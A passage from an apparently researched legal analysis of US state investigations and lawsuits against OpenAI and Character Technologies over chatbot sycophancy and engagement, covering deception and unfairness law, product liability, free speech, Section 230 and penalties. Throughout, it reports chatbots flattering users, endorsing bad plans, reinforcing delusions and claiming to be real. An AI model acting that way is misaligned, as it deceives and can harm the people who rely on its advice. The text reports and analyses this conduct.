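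The seventh demand is that companies judge staff and leaders on safety outcomes "instead of just user growth or revenue", so a manager could have both a growth target and a safety target. That manager would have to trade one off against the other, which the sixth demand seems to forbid. Companies can meet both demands if release reviewers have no growth targets and everyone else has both kinds of target.

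Complete separation is impossible, because delaying a model costs money and someone has to decide how long a delay to accept. A realistic version would let a safety reviewer block a release and would require any executive who overrules the reviewer to explain why in writing. OpenAI took a step in this direction in May 2025, when it promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, but it didn't specify what part usage figures may play in the decision.

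Some signers evidently saw profit as central. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), Bird accuses the companies of using practices that "lure children into addiction to their platforms". Her claim is about intent, and the letter she signed is more cautious. Testing her claim would require launch records, managers' targets and internal messages, which a company is unlikely to volunteer in reply to a letter.

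### Replies by the deadline

Within days, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Epoch Times, in a statement Friedman quotes, that the company was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns. The rest of the statement was about training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world support. In the statement, OpenAI didn't mention sycophancy, dark patterns or revenue, and it didn't accept any of the 16 demands. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies didn't respond before the article came out.

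No public record shows a formal reply from OpenAI or any of the other 12 companies by 16 January 2026. The companies may have replied privately, since the attorneys general had asked them to email their answers and dates for meetings to officials in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Nobody has published a list of who responded.

OpenAI took some steps that match the demands about children, such as adding the under-18 principles to its Model Spec that December and starting to roll out age prediction in January. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT and promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue. The timing was probably a coincidence, and the promise was not addressed to the states, but it is the closest OpenAI has come to publicly answering the sixth demand.

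### How closely the letter connects to the subpoena

The letter and the June 2026 subpoena both cover sycophancy, engagement, children, older people and company policies. Engagement is a minor theme in the letter but a separate subject on the Wall Street Journal's list of what the subpoena covers. Advertising and health data are also on that list but don't feature in the letter. The letter's signatories include New York, which served the subpoena, and Colorado, which reportedly helps lead the investigation. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said in December that he expected his colleagues to "remain active and engaged" in the coming year, according to Inside Investigator.

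This makes it quite likely that the letter influenced the subpoena, and the letter is the best public guide to what the states mean by "model sycophancy". But this doesn't establish that the subpoena enforces the letter. New York wasn't among the four states that led the letter, and OpenAI is the only company known to have received this subpoena. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) states in its headline that the subpoena names sycophancy as a "design flaw". The Journal's list contains only the words "model sycophancy", so Tech Times may well have added the idea of a flaw.

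Forty-two attorneys general signed the letter, and many outlets report that 42 are behind the subpoena, but no source shows that they are the same 42. If the subpoena comes from 42 states, as some headlines say, the groups must differ, because only 38 states signed the letter. California and Texas did not sign, so the groups also differ if ConsumerAffairs is right that California helps lead the investigation.

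## How consumer-protection law applies to sycophancy and engagement

In their December letter, the attorneys general suggested that sycophantic chatbots might break the laws against unfair and deceptive practices, but they didn't explain how. Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and a state can win by proving either. No court is known to have applied either test to a chatbot's flattery. The closest guidance comes from the tests themselves, a 2025 ruling on another company's chatbot, and the cases that states and one young woman have brought against social media companies.

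### Deception in OpenAI's claims about safety

Most states follow some version of the deception test that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection regulator, uses. The state has to show that:

- the company made a statement, left something out or engaged in some other practice
- this was likely to mislead a customer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances
- the point was material, meaning likely to affect what the customer chose or did with the product

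The state usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that any particular customer believed the claim. If the company aimed the claim at children, the question is what a reasonable child would have understood.

OpenAI's promises of "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation" are an obvious target for a deception claim. OpenAI plainly made them, and a reasonable customer would probably take "rigorous measurement" to cover dangers that the company's staff already knew about. In April 2025, OpenAI's measurement did not cover sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. Materiality should be easy to show, because regulators generally presume that safety claims matter to customers.

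A state could also allege that OpenAI misled users by omission. OpenAI told users that the April update would feel more "intuitive and effective", but didn't tell them that some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. This would be harder to prove, because a company doesn't have to publish every doubt its staff raise. The state would need to show that leaving this out made OpenAI's promise misleading.

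### Deception in the flattering answer

The other theory is that a sycophantic answer is itself deceptive. Suppose ChatGPT tells the user who sells candles at a loss that the business plan is brilliant. A court might treat that as OpenAI's statement because OpenAI's product wrote it, though the company would reply that nobody there knew about the business. Praise is also an opinion, and opinions are hard to call false. The state's best answer is that the user reasonably took the praise for an honest assessment, when training on user approval had biased it.

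Materiality is the hardest element to prove. Deception law mainly protects choices about the product on sale, which is ChatGPT, but the praise was about candles. A state could argue that flattery makes ChatGPT seem a better adviser than it is, so people keep using and paying for it. Experiments give this argument some support, because people in them trusted a flattering chatbot more, but no court has tested it. The state would also need to show how often such answers misled people across millions of private conversations.

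A claim about OpenAI's public statements is easier to prove than one about ChatGPT's replies, because the statements are fixed and dated, and the state can compare them with internal test results without proving what ChatGPT told anyone. The states that have sued seem to agree. Bernard and Hendrix found that the primary charge in the eight October lawsuits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The lawsuits cite sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement.

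Kentucky combined the theories in its suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by defence lawyers, calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the company failed to disclose that its chatbots could assure children they were real. The alleged deception is the company's silence about the chatbots' lies, so Kentucky doesn't need a court to treat those lies as the company's own statements. A state could similarly argue that OpenAI failed to tell users how strongly ChatGPT tended to agree with them.

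### Vague praise and warnings

One natural reply OpenAI has to a deception claim is that its statements were puffery, the legal term for vague praise that no reasonable customer treats as fact. The strength of this reply depends on the statement.

| Statement | Specific enough to be false? | Evidence that would make it misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The April 2025 update "improved both intelligence and personality" | Probably not | Test results showing that the model had become worse |
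| OpenAI practises "rigorous measurement" | Arguably | No test for a risk that staff had discussed |
| "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" | Yes | Records of time spent as a target or training signal |

The most specific of these claims also seems to be the most accurate, which is a difficulty for the states. The vaguer claims are less accurate but easier to defend as puffery.

OpenAI can also reply that it warned people, because ChatGPT shows users a notice that it can make mistakes. A warning defeats a deception claim only if it corrects the particular false impression, and this one probably doesn't. It leads users to expect errors in any direction, but sycophantic errors favour what the user already hopes or believes, and users would likely want to know that.

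OpenAI's detailed account of sycophancy from May 2025 is a much better disclosure. But it was mostly about one update that the company had already withdrawn, and probably few ChatGPT users read it.

### Unfairness

Under the federal test that many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

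According to theinnovationattorney, OpenAI may have acted unfairly if it trained ChatGPT for approval at the expense of accuracy, knew of this conflict when it released ChatGPT, and tested it too little. The newsletter adds that a state need not prove that any specific consumer suffered harm. That is right for deception but understates what unfairness requires. A state can rely on likely injury without identifying a particular victim, but it must show that the injury is substantial.

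Lost money and damaged health normally count as substantial injury, and so can a small loss to a very large number of people. Emotional upset alone ordinarily doesn't. This is a problem for the states, because the best experiments on sycophancy found changes in attitude, such as people feeling more convinced they were right after a quarrel. Suicide and psychosis are clearly substantial injuries, but the evidence that sycophancy causes them is much weaker. Financial losses from plans that a chatbot overpraised might be the easiest injury to argue, but researchers have hardly measured them.

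Whether users could have avoided the injury depends on what they knew and could do. Most can switch to another chatbot, choose a more candid personality or ask a friend, but they can't avoid a bias they don't notice. Someone in a manic episode is especially unlikely to notice that a chatbot is encouraging them. The April 2025 update gives the states a fairly strong argument on this point because OpenAI changed the default model with little explanation.

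OpenAI would probably count everything people gain from ChatGPT as a benefit. But the states aren't proposing to abolish ChatGPT, so the fairer comparison is with a less sycophantic version. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at many tasks, so a chatbot doesn't seem to need flattery to be useful. The remaining benefit is that some people liked GPT-4o's manner and felt it helped them. A court would have to decide how much of this came from the model's warmth, which OpenAI could have kept, and how much from its agreeing with them.

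The unfairness claim therefore looks most promising for children and for people in a mental health crisis. It is fairly weak for most adults.

### An adult who prefers an agreeable chatbot

Suppose a 50-year-old woman pays for ChatGPT, selects the "friendly" personality and has read the notice that it can make mistakes. Most evenings she tells it about a feud with her sister. ChatGPT takes her side, she enjoys the conversations, and after three months she stops answering her sister's calls.

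A deceptive statement is hard to find here. OpenAI offered her a friendly chatbot and warned her that it could be wrong. She might point to the Model Spec's rule against flattery, but OpenAI would call that a goal rather than a guarantee. An unfairness claim would also be difficult. Losing a sister is serious, but regulators would probably see it as a subjective harm, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT caused it. She also chose the personality, could have changed it, and valued the result.

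A state would probably lose on these facts, and that seems right. Consumer-protection law generally lets adults buy things that may be bad for them, as long as the seller describes them honestly. The case would be quite different if OpenAI had kept private tests showing that the friendly setting gave much worse advice about family disputes, because the notice would then have left out the fact most relevant to her choice. It would also be different if she had told ChatGPT about a secret mission and a week without sleep, because OpenAI could not as easily rely on her ability to choose.

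### New York's powers

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, can use two main statutes. The first, Executive Law 63(12), lets her sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Misleading conduct can count as fraud under this law without proof of intent, and a single practice counts as repeated if it affects more than one person. The statute also authorises subpoenas, and a court can order a company to stop the conduct, repay customers and give up its profits. James used it in her civil fraud case against Donald Trump's company.

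The other statute, General Business Law 349, specifically covers consumer protection. For decades it prohibited only deception, which made it one of the narrower state consumer-protection laws, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York expands consumer protection law giving the AG broader powers* (2026). James proposed the FAIR Business Practices Act to expand it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and it took effect on 17 February 2026.

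The attorney general can now also challenge unfair and abusive practices, and she no longer has to show that the conduct was "consumer-oriented" (Arnold & Porter, *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power*, 2026). The second change matters little for ChatGPT's ordinary users, who are consumers, but it could help with claims about sales to businesses. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the statute only for deception (HSF Kramer, 2026).

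New York's definition of unfairness closely follows the federal test. Its definition of "abusive" may suit sycophancy better. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

- the person's lack of understanding of the product's risks
- their inability to protect their own interests
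- their reasonable reliance on the company to act in those interests

The categories come from federal consumer-finance law. JD Supra's *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of financial products, had urged New York to adopt them. They don't require proof of substantial injury, which is the hardest thing to prove in the unfairness case. A state could argue that people rely on ChatGPT for advice that serves their interests, and that OpenAI exploits this reliance by training the model to win their approval. The state would still have to show that the reliance was reasonable and that OpenAI took unreasonable advantage of it, and there is little case law on either question outside finance.

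The timing also helps OpenAI. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, four days before the new powers took effect. New York courts don't usually apply new liability to earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly intended that. New York would therefore probably have to rely on deception or Executive Law 63(12) for GPT-4o's time in ChatGPT, including the sycophantic update. The new powers cover later models, including those OpenAI released in 2026 despite lower scores on some safety tests.

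### How the states' tests differ

The coalition's members can share evidence but have to sue under their own laws. California forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and has a separate statute on false advertising. Colorado's general ban applies only if a company acted knowingly or recklessly, so internal warnings would matter more there than in states that ignore intent. Some states use an older and looser unfairness test, based on whether a practice offends public policy or is unethical or oppressive. New Mexico prohibits "unconscionable" practices, which take gross advantage of a customer's lack of knowledge or capacity.

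Penalties vary too. New York's maximum under section 349 is $5,000 for each violation, but the total often depends more on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $500 million if a court counted each of 100,000 misled subscribers as a violation, but $5,000 if it counted only the one misleading web page they saw.

### Product defects and failure to warn

Injured people more often sue under product liability, which covers harm from a defective design or an inadequate warning. Courts commonly test for a design defect by weighing the product's risks against its benefits and considering whether a safer design was feasible. A failure-to-warn claim depends on whether the company knew or should have known of a danger that users wouldn't recognise. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit against OpenAI in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide in 2025, combined product-liability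 claims with others.

Traditionally, this law covers products such as ladders and cars, so a court must decide whether a chatbot is a product at all. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, sets out her rulings, including these:

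- Character.AI could count as a product rather than merely a service.
- Garcia had adequately alleged that the defendants owed a duty of care, so her negligence claim could continue.
- Her product liability claims against Google could continue, on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI.

Conway also allowed Garcia's claim under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair practices to proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

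At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore didn't decide whether Character.AI was defective, whether anyone had deceived Sewell or whether the chatbot had caused his death. She also limited the product ruling to harm from defects in the app, as opposed to ideas or expressions within it. Missing age checks clearly count as defects in the app, but it is much less clear whether sycophancy does, because the alleged defect appears in what the chatbot expresses.

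### The social media precedent

The states' strongest recent results are against social media companies. The states argue that a company can be liable for designing a product to hold attention, regardless of what users post on it. In a typical case, Kentucky alleges that TikTok used recommendations, infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications to exploit young people's vulnerabilities, and misled parents about its safety tools. A state judge let those claims proceed in February 2026, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*.

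Two juries reached verdicts in March. In Los Angeles, a woman identified as K.G.M. sued over her compulsive childhood use of YouTube and Instagram. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). This was a negligence case, not a consumer-protection case. On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors found that the company had been negligent in the platform's design or operation, that it had failed to warn of a danger users wouldn't realise, and that each failure was a "substantial factor" in harming K.G.M.

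The other verdict, in New Mexico, is closer to a possible case against OpenAI because the state brought the suit under a consumer-protection law. Jurors found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in unconscionable practices that took advantage of children's inexperience, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. The legal news service MLex reports that the jury counted 37,500 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each, or $187.5 million, and that its finding on unconscionable practices doubled the penalty to $375 million. Much of the case concerned child sexual exploitation, so the verdict was not only about design that holds users' attention.

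Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the total at roughly $18 billion. That figure is a maximum because some of the payment depends on whether rival platforms accept similar terms, as do some of the restrictions (Insurance Journal, *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims*, 2026; California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

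| Main settlement term | Now | If rivals agree to similar terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment over ten years | $12.19 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Default daily limit for under-18s | Two hours | One hour |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block. Meta must also hide like counts from under-18s, stop notifications at night and during school hours, check ages more reliably and accept an independent auditor. A court order prohibits Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. A judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

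Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and a settlement doesn't bind other courts. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some critics doubt the terms would have survived constitutional review if a law or a court had imposed them. The settlement is therefore better evidence of what a company will accept to end a trial than of what a state could win.

### Where the comparison with chatbots holds

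Like Meta, OpenAI runs experiments on its users, tracks whether they come back, makes public claims about safety and employs people who study the effects of its products. These similarities matter to a lawsuit. Insurance Journal reported that in the first week of the federal trial, jurors heard from current and former Meta employees who had designed its platforms and studied how teenagers used them. Members of OpenAI's Model Behavior team could give similar testimony.

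The comparison works best for features such as notifications and offers to continue a conversation, which a court can examine without judging the content of any answer. It works less well for sycophancy, which consists of what the chatbot writes, whereas infinite scrolling operates the same way whatever the posts are about. A state could reply that the relevant design is the training, since OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up clicks before ChatGPT had written any of the answers. That is probably the best way to present the claim, although the harm would still come from what ChatGPT tells users.

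OpenAI's commercial motive also differs from Meta's. Meta can show more advertisements to someone who scrolls for longer, whereas a longer conversation can cost OpenAI money. A state would have a better case if it accused OpenAI of seeking return visits and subscriptions than if it accused the company of seeking long sessions.

Meta's time limits would also do little about flattery, because a chatbot can endorse a terrible decision in five minutes. The independent auditor and the ban on misleading safety claims would suit chatbots much better. An auditor could check sycophancy scores before a release, which is close to what the attorneys general requested in December.

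### Free speech

The First Amendment limits how far courts and states can punish or restrict speech. It offers OpenAI little help if a state challenges the company's own safety claims, because misleading commercial statements have no constitutional protection. It matters much more if a state challenges ChatGPT's answers, because an order to make the chatbot less agreeable would regulate what it writes.

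Character Technologies raised this defence in *Garcia*. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, leaving that question open for later in the case. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 590 The Answer, includes her qualification, "at this stage". Courthouse News went too far in reporting a ruling that language models are not speech, as did the Tech Justice Law Project in writing that the outputs were not protected. Conway also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

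Free-speech advocates dislike the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory", and Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that, without First Amendment protection, a government could dictate chatbots' answers on political questions such as gender. The concern is serious, and a higher court may well conclude that a chatbot's answers deserve some protection. But protection wouldn't necessarily defeat the states, since the law can punish fraud and false advertising even though they consist of words. It would mainly make ordinary praise and advice harder to regulate.

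In July 2025 Conway refused to certify the question for an early appeal, so her order remains one trial judge's preliminary view. Settlements could delay a clearer answer. Rinkerman notes that the parties in a similar Colorado case against Character Technologies reported an agreement in principle in January 2026.

The issue has since come up in a federal case against OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has moved to dismiss the case, and the widow of one of the victims replied that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The case is about help with planning an attack, so even a clear ruling might not settle how the law treats flattery.

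### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It was the social media companies' main defence, and courts have been narrowing it. On 10 April 2026, Massachusetts's top court unanimously let the state's case against Meta continue. CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026) reports that the court was the first state high court to consider whether Section 230 blocks claims over addictive design. The judges held that Massachusetts was not trying to hold Meta liable for its users' posts.

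That appeal covered only Section 230, so the court didn't decide whether Instagram's design was unfair or whether Meta had deceived anyone. Law professor Goldman argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the decision severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and perhaps makes it useless there. Meta asked the US Supreme Court for more time to seek review, but Massachusetts later joined the August settlement, so the Supreme Court may never hear the case.

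In Los Angeles on 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the K.G.M. verdict, rejecting both the Section 230 and the First Amendment defences. She found ample evidence to support the verdict, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that Meta and Google plan to appeal.

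OpenAI has a weaker Section 230 defense than Meta because ChatGPT writes its own answers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Anderson of the Daily Journal that the statute doesn't apply because "OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". He is probably right about flattering replies that ChatGPT wrote itself, but OpenAI might have a better argument where ChatGPT merely repeats a website. Theinnovationattorney points out that courts have yet to decide how the statute applies to AI-generated answers.

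A chatbot company therefore has nearly the opposite problem from a social media company. The more clearly the words come from OpenAI's product, the less Section 230 protects the company, but the more easily it can argue that a lawsuit punishes its speech.

### Federal efforts to displace state law

Congress can override state law, a power known as pre-emption. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt "cumbersome" state AI laws to prevent a "fragmented patchwork" of regulation. The proposal, which Rinkerman quotes, also mentions respect for states' rights. The recommendation doesn't by itself block any lawsuit.

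If Congress restricted state action on AI, the effect on cases like these would depend on the law's wording. A ban on state laws written specifically for AI might not affect these cases, because statutes against deception apply to chatbots as they do to other products, but a ban on state enforcement against AI developers could stop them. The states therefore have a strong reason to base their claims on general consumer-protection law while Congress considers the question.

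Suits against OpenAI have so far produced procedural rulings on how state and federal courts divide cases. In September 2026 a federal judge sent Florida's consumer-protection suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In April another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, ruled that a similar case pending in state court was not reason enough to pause or dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide, according to Courthouse News. Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT was defective or whether OpenAI had misled anyone.

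### Causation

OpenAI's best factual defence in the private cases is that ChatGPT didn't cause the harm. In the Raine case, it relies on the teenager's earlier risk factors. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the Florida State University case, the company argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The K.G.M. verdict shows that a plaintiff can overcome such a defence without proving that a product was the only cause. However, proving that it was a "substantial factor" is still difficult when the person was already ill.

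A state that sues for deception can seek penalties and a court order by showing that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead people, even if it can't prove that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In New Mexico, the penalty depended on the number of violations, not the number of injured children. Causation matters more if the state wants money returned to customers, because the state must normally connect the deception with what they paid.

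To prove unfairness, a state must show that the practice caused injury or was likely to, but it can show this for users as a group. Suppose an A/B test found that a more sycophantic model raised the number of users in crisis from 700 to 770 per million. Nobody could identify which 70 people in each million the change had harmed, so each of them might lose a private lawsuit, but a state could use the same result as strong evidence of likely injury.

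## State lawsuits against OpenAI over the same conduct

Florida sued OpenAI without any test result of that kind. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the case in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026, eleven days before New York served the joint subpoena. He named five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally as defendants. Ten more states had sued by mid-November. Eight of them filed on a single day in October, followed by Texas and California. Most of these suits cite sycophancy or engagement, mainly to support a broader claim that OpenAI called a dangerous product safe.

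### How Florida connects flattery with money

The argument about sycophancy fills only a few pages of the Florida Attorney General's office's *Complaint* (2026), which runs to 83. Florida alleges that OpenAI makes money "through ChatGPT affirming whatever users tell it". It describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 and designed to draw people into ever deeper conversations, partly through a "purposeful reluctance" to tell them no. According to Florida, those conversations benefit OpenAI in three ways:

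- They supply training data. A chatbot that sounds like a friend also encourages people, especially young ones, to share private information.
- They lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions so that they can keep talking.
- They raise OpenAI's market value by increasing the use of ChatGPT.

The claim about data is the easiest to prove, because ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI train on users' conversations. Florida's main example for the claim about subscriptions is Allan Brooks, the Ontario recruiter who came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Florida says ChatGPT told him he needed a paid plan to fully work out the theory, and he upgraded immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

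Brooks is only one customer, but his case suggests that long conversations could give other free users a reason to upgrade, because paid plans allow more use. After a user upgrades, longer conversations mostly add to OpenAI's costs.

Florida's lawsuit omits stronger public evidence for a claim about return visits: the A/B tests, the reward based on thumbs-up clicks and the employees' accounts of the April 2025 model's retention, which The New York Times had published six months earlier. The lawsuit relies on The Washington Post's ten-to-one ratio to show that ChatGPT avoids saying no, but that ratio doesn't measure how long anyone stayed.

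Florida's dates are also a problem. Researchers had measured sycophancy in OpenAI's models by 2023, so it can't have been a new feature in 2025. Florida lists Adam Raine, Brooks and three others as users of GPT-4o, and in the same sentence quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become too supportive. But OpenAI was describing the April 2025 update, and neither Raine's case nor Brooks's involves that update.

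Florida's claim that OpenAI intended all this is an inference. The state's lawyers plead everything except OpenAI's public statements "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim first-hand knowledge. Their footnotes on sycophancy cite news stories, research, advocacy reports and one of OpenAI's own posts, but no internal document.

### Florida's ten counts and what it wants

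None of Florida's ten counts uses the word "sycophancy". Some of them do cover engagement and imitated emotion.

| Count | Legal claim | Closest link to sycophancy or engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | Unfair practices; unconscionable practices | Features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use"; imitated emotion that wins users' trust |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | False claims of safety; first-person pronouns and emotive language |
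| 4 | Unfair practices, based on federal children's privacy rules | Collecting data from under-13s without their parents' consent |
| 5, 6 | Negligence; gross negligence | Too little safety testing |
| 7, 8 | Defective design; failure to warn | Behavioural addiction in teenagers |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation (against OpenAI but not Altman) | The claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" |
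| 10 | Public nuisance | Harm to public health, including "AI addiction" |

In the third count, Florida treats it as a false statement by OpenAI that its product has human characteristics when ChatGPT writes "I" or expresses a feeling. If a court agreed, a state could more easily argue that a chatbot's insincere praise is also the company's statement.

Florida supports the point with a 2025 experiment in which people identified one of OpenAI's models as the human more often than they identified the actual person. But those participants didn't know which of their two chat partners was the machine, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT knows they are talking to one. The argument therefore seems weak for most adults and stronger for young children.

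Florida is asking for a jury trial, damages (including punitive damages), legal costs and civil penalties. It also wants a permanent order against the practices it lists, with detailed rules on collecting data from children under 13. The requested orders don't specifically require OpenAI to reduce or measure sycophancy. A judge could order OpenAI to stop using features that promote compulsive use, but the two sides would then have to argue over whether flattery is such a feature.

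### What $10,000 per violation could mean

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection law. "Wilful" includes conduct that the company should have known was unfair or deceptive, so it is easier to prove than it sounds. It is less clear what counts as one violation.

Florida says ChatGPT has "millions" of users in the state, tens of thousands of them under 13. Suppose the true figures are 3 million and 20,000. The maximum penalty would then depend on what the court counts:

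| One violation for each | Violations | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive statement or omission listed in count 3 | 5 | $50,000 |
| User under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| User in Florida | 3 million | $30 billion |

OpenAI could easily pay the first sum, while the last, $30 billion, is about 60% of its annualised revenue in November 2026. A judge can set an amount well below the maximum, and the Constitution limits excessive fines, so $30 billion isn't a realistic forecast. But the range helps explain why companies settle such cases.

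The way courts count violations also gives states a reason to focus on OpenAI's public claims about safety. OpenAI made those claims to everyone, so a state can multiply the penalty by the number of people who saw them. To win a penalty for each sycophantic answer, a state would have to count those answers or persuade the court to accept an estimate from a sample.

### Kentucky's earlier case against Character.AI

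Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, but Kentucky had already sued another chatbot company, Character Technologies, in January 2026, alleging that its Character.AI app targeted children and led to self-harm. Kentucky's suit seems to be the first by a state against a company whose main product is a chatbot. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* also mentions Utah's suit against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, which alleges that Snap's chatbot contributes to social media addiction. Whether Kentucky's was the first state suit over a chatbot depends partly on whether one counts Utah's, since the chatbot is one part of a case about a social media company.

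Kentucky and Florida both object to chatbots that seem human, but Kentucky has the easier case because Character.AI's characters could allegedly assure children they were real. ChatGPT presents itself as an AI, so Florida has to argue that the chatbot's tone still misleads people.

### The eight suits of 14 October

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states use the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The eight cases are still separate, and a ruling in one state doesn't bind judges in the others.

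The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They say ChatGPT abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks, as Platformer reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also accuse OpenAI of trying to make users dependent on ChatGPT through flattery and imitated emotion.

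This version has an advantage over Florida's because it connects flattery to physical injuries. Someone who trusts a chatbot is presumably more likely to follow its advice about mixing drugs. The experiments on personal advice offer some support for the link between flattery and trust, but they didn't test whether that trust led anyone to follow dangerous advice.

The states still use sycophancy only as supporting evidence in these cases. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) covers a joint press conference by four of the attorneys general. In its account, they talk about injured children, false medical advice and a company racing to gain users, but not flattery. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, came closest in a separate statement, which accused ChatGPT of harming people while "pretending to be their fake friend".

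The suits also differ in some respects:

- Montana adds a claim under state privacy law, because of the way OpenAI collects data.
- Iowa adds a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.
- Some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless developers can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values.
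- The states put varying emphasis on what OpenAI told parents.

All eight seek penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. The demand about self-improving models is by far the most ambitious and has little to do with how a chatbot treats its users. A state judge would probably struggle to decide whether a model's values were good enough.

All of the eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. Counting Florida and Texas, Republicans brought nine of the ten state suits over ChatGPT's treatment of users. By contrast, attorneys general from both parties signed the joint letter of December 2025. Democratic offices may prefer to wait for documents from the joint investigation, but none is known to have said so.

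Bird said the states filed separately so each could use its own consumer-protection law. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, told reporters that he wanted Nebraska parents on a Nebraska jury. Kris Kobach of Kansas argued that waiting for Congress would be "foolish", because it had more than 150 bills on the subject and hadn't held a committee vote on most of them. The suits also followed Meta's settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), which probably encouraged the states.

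### Texas borrows from Florida

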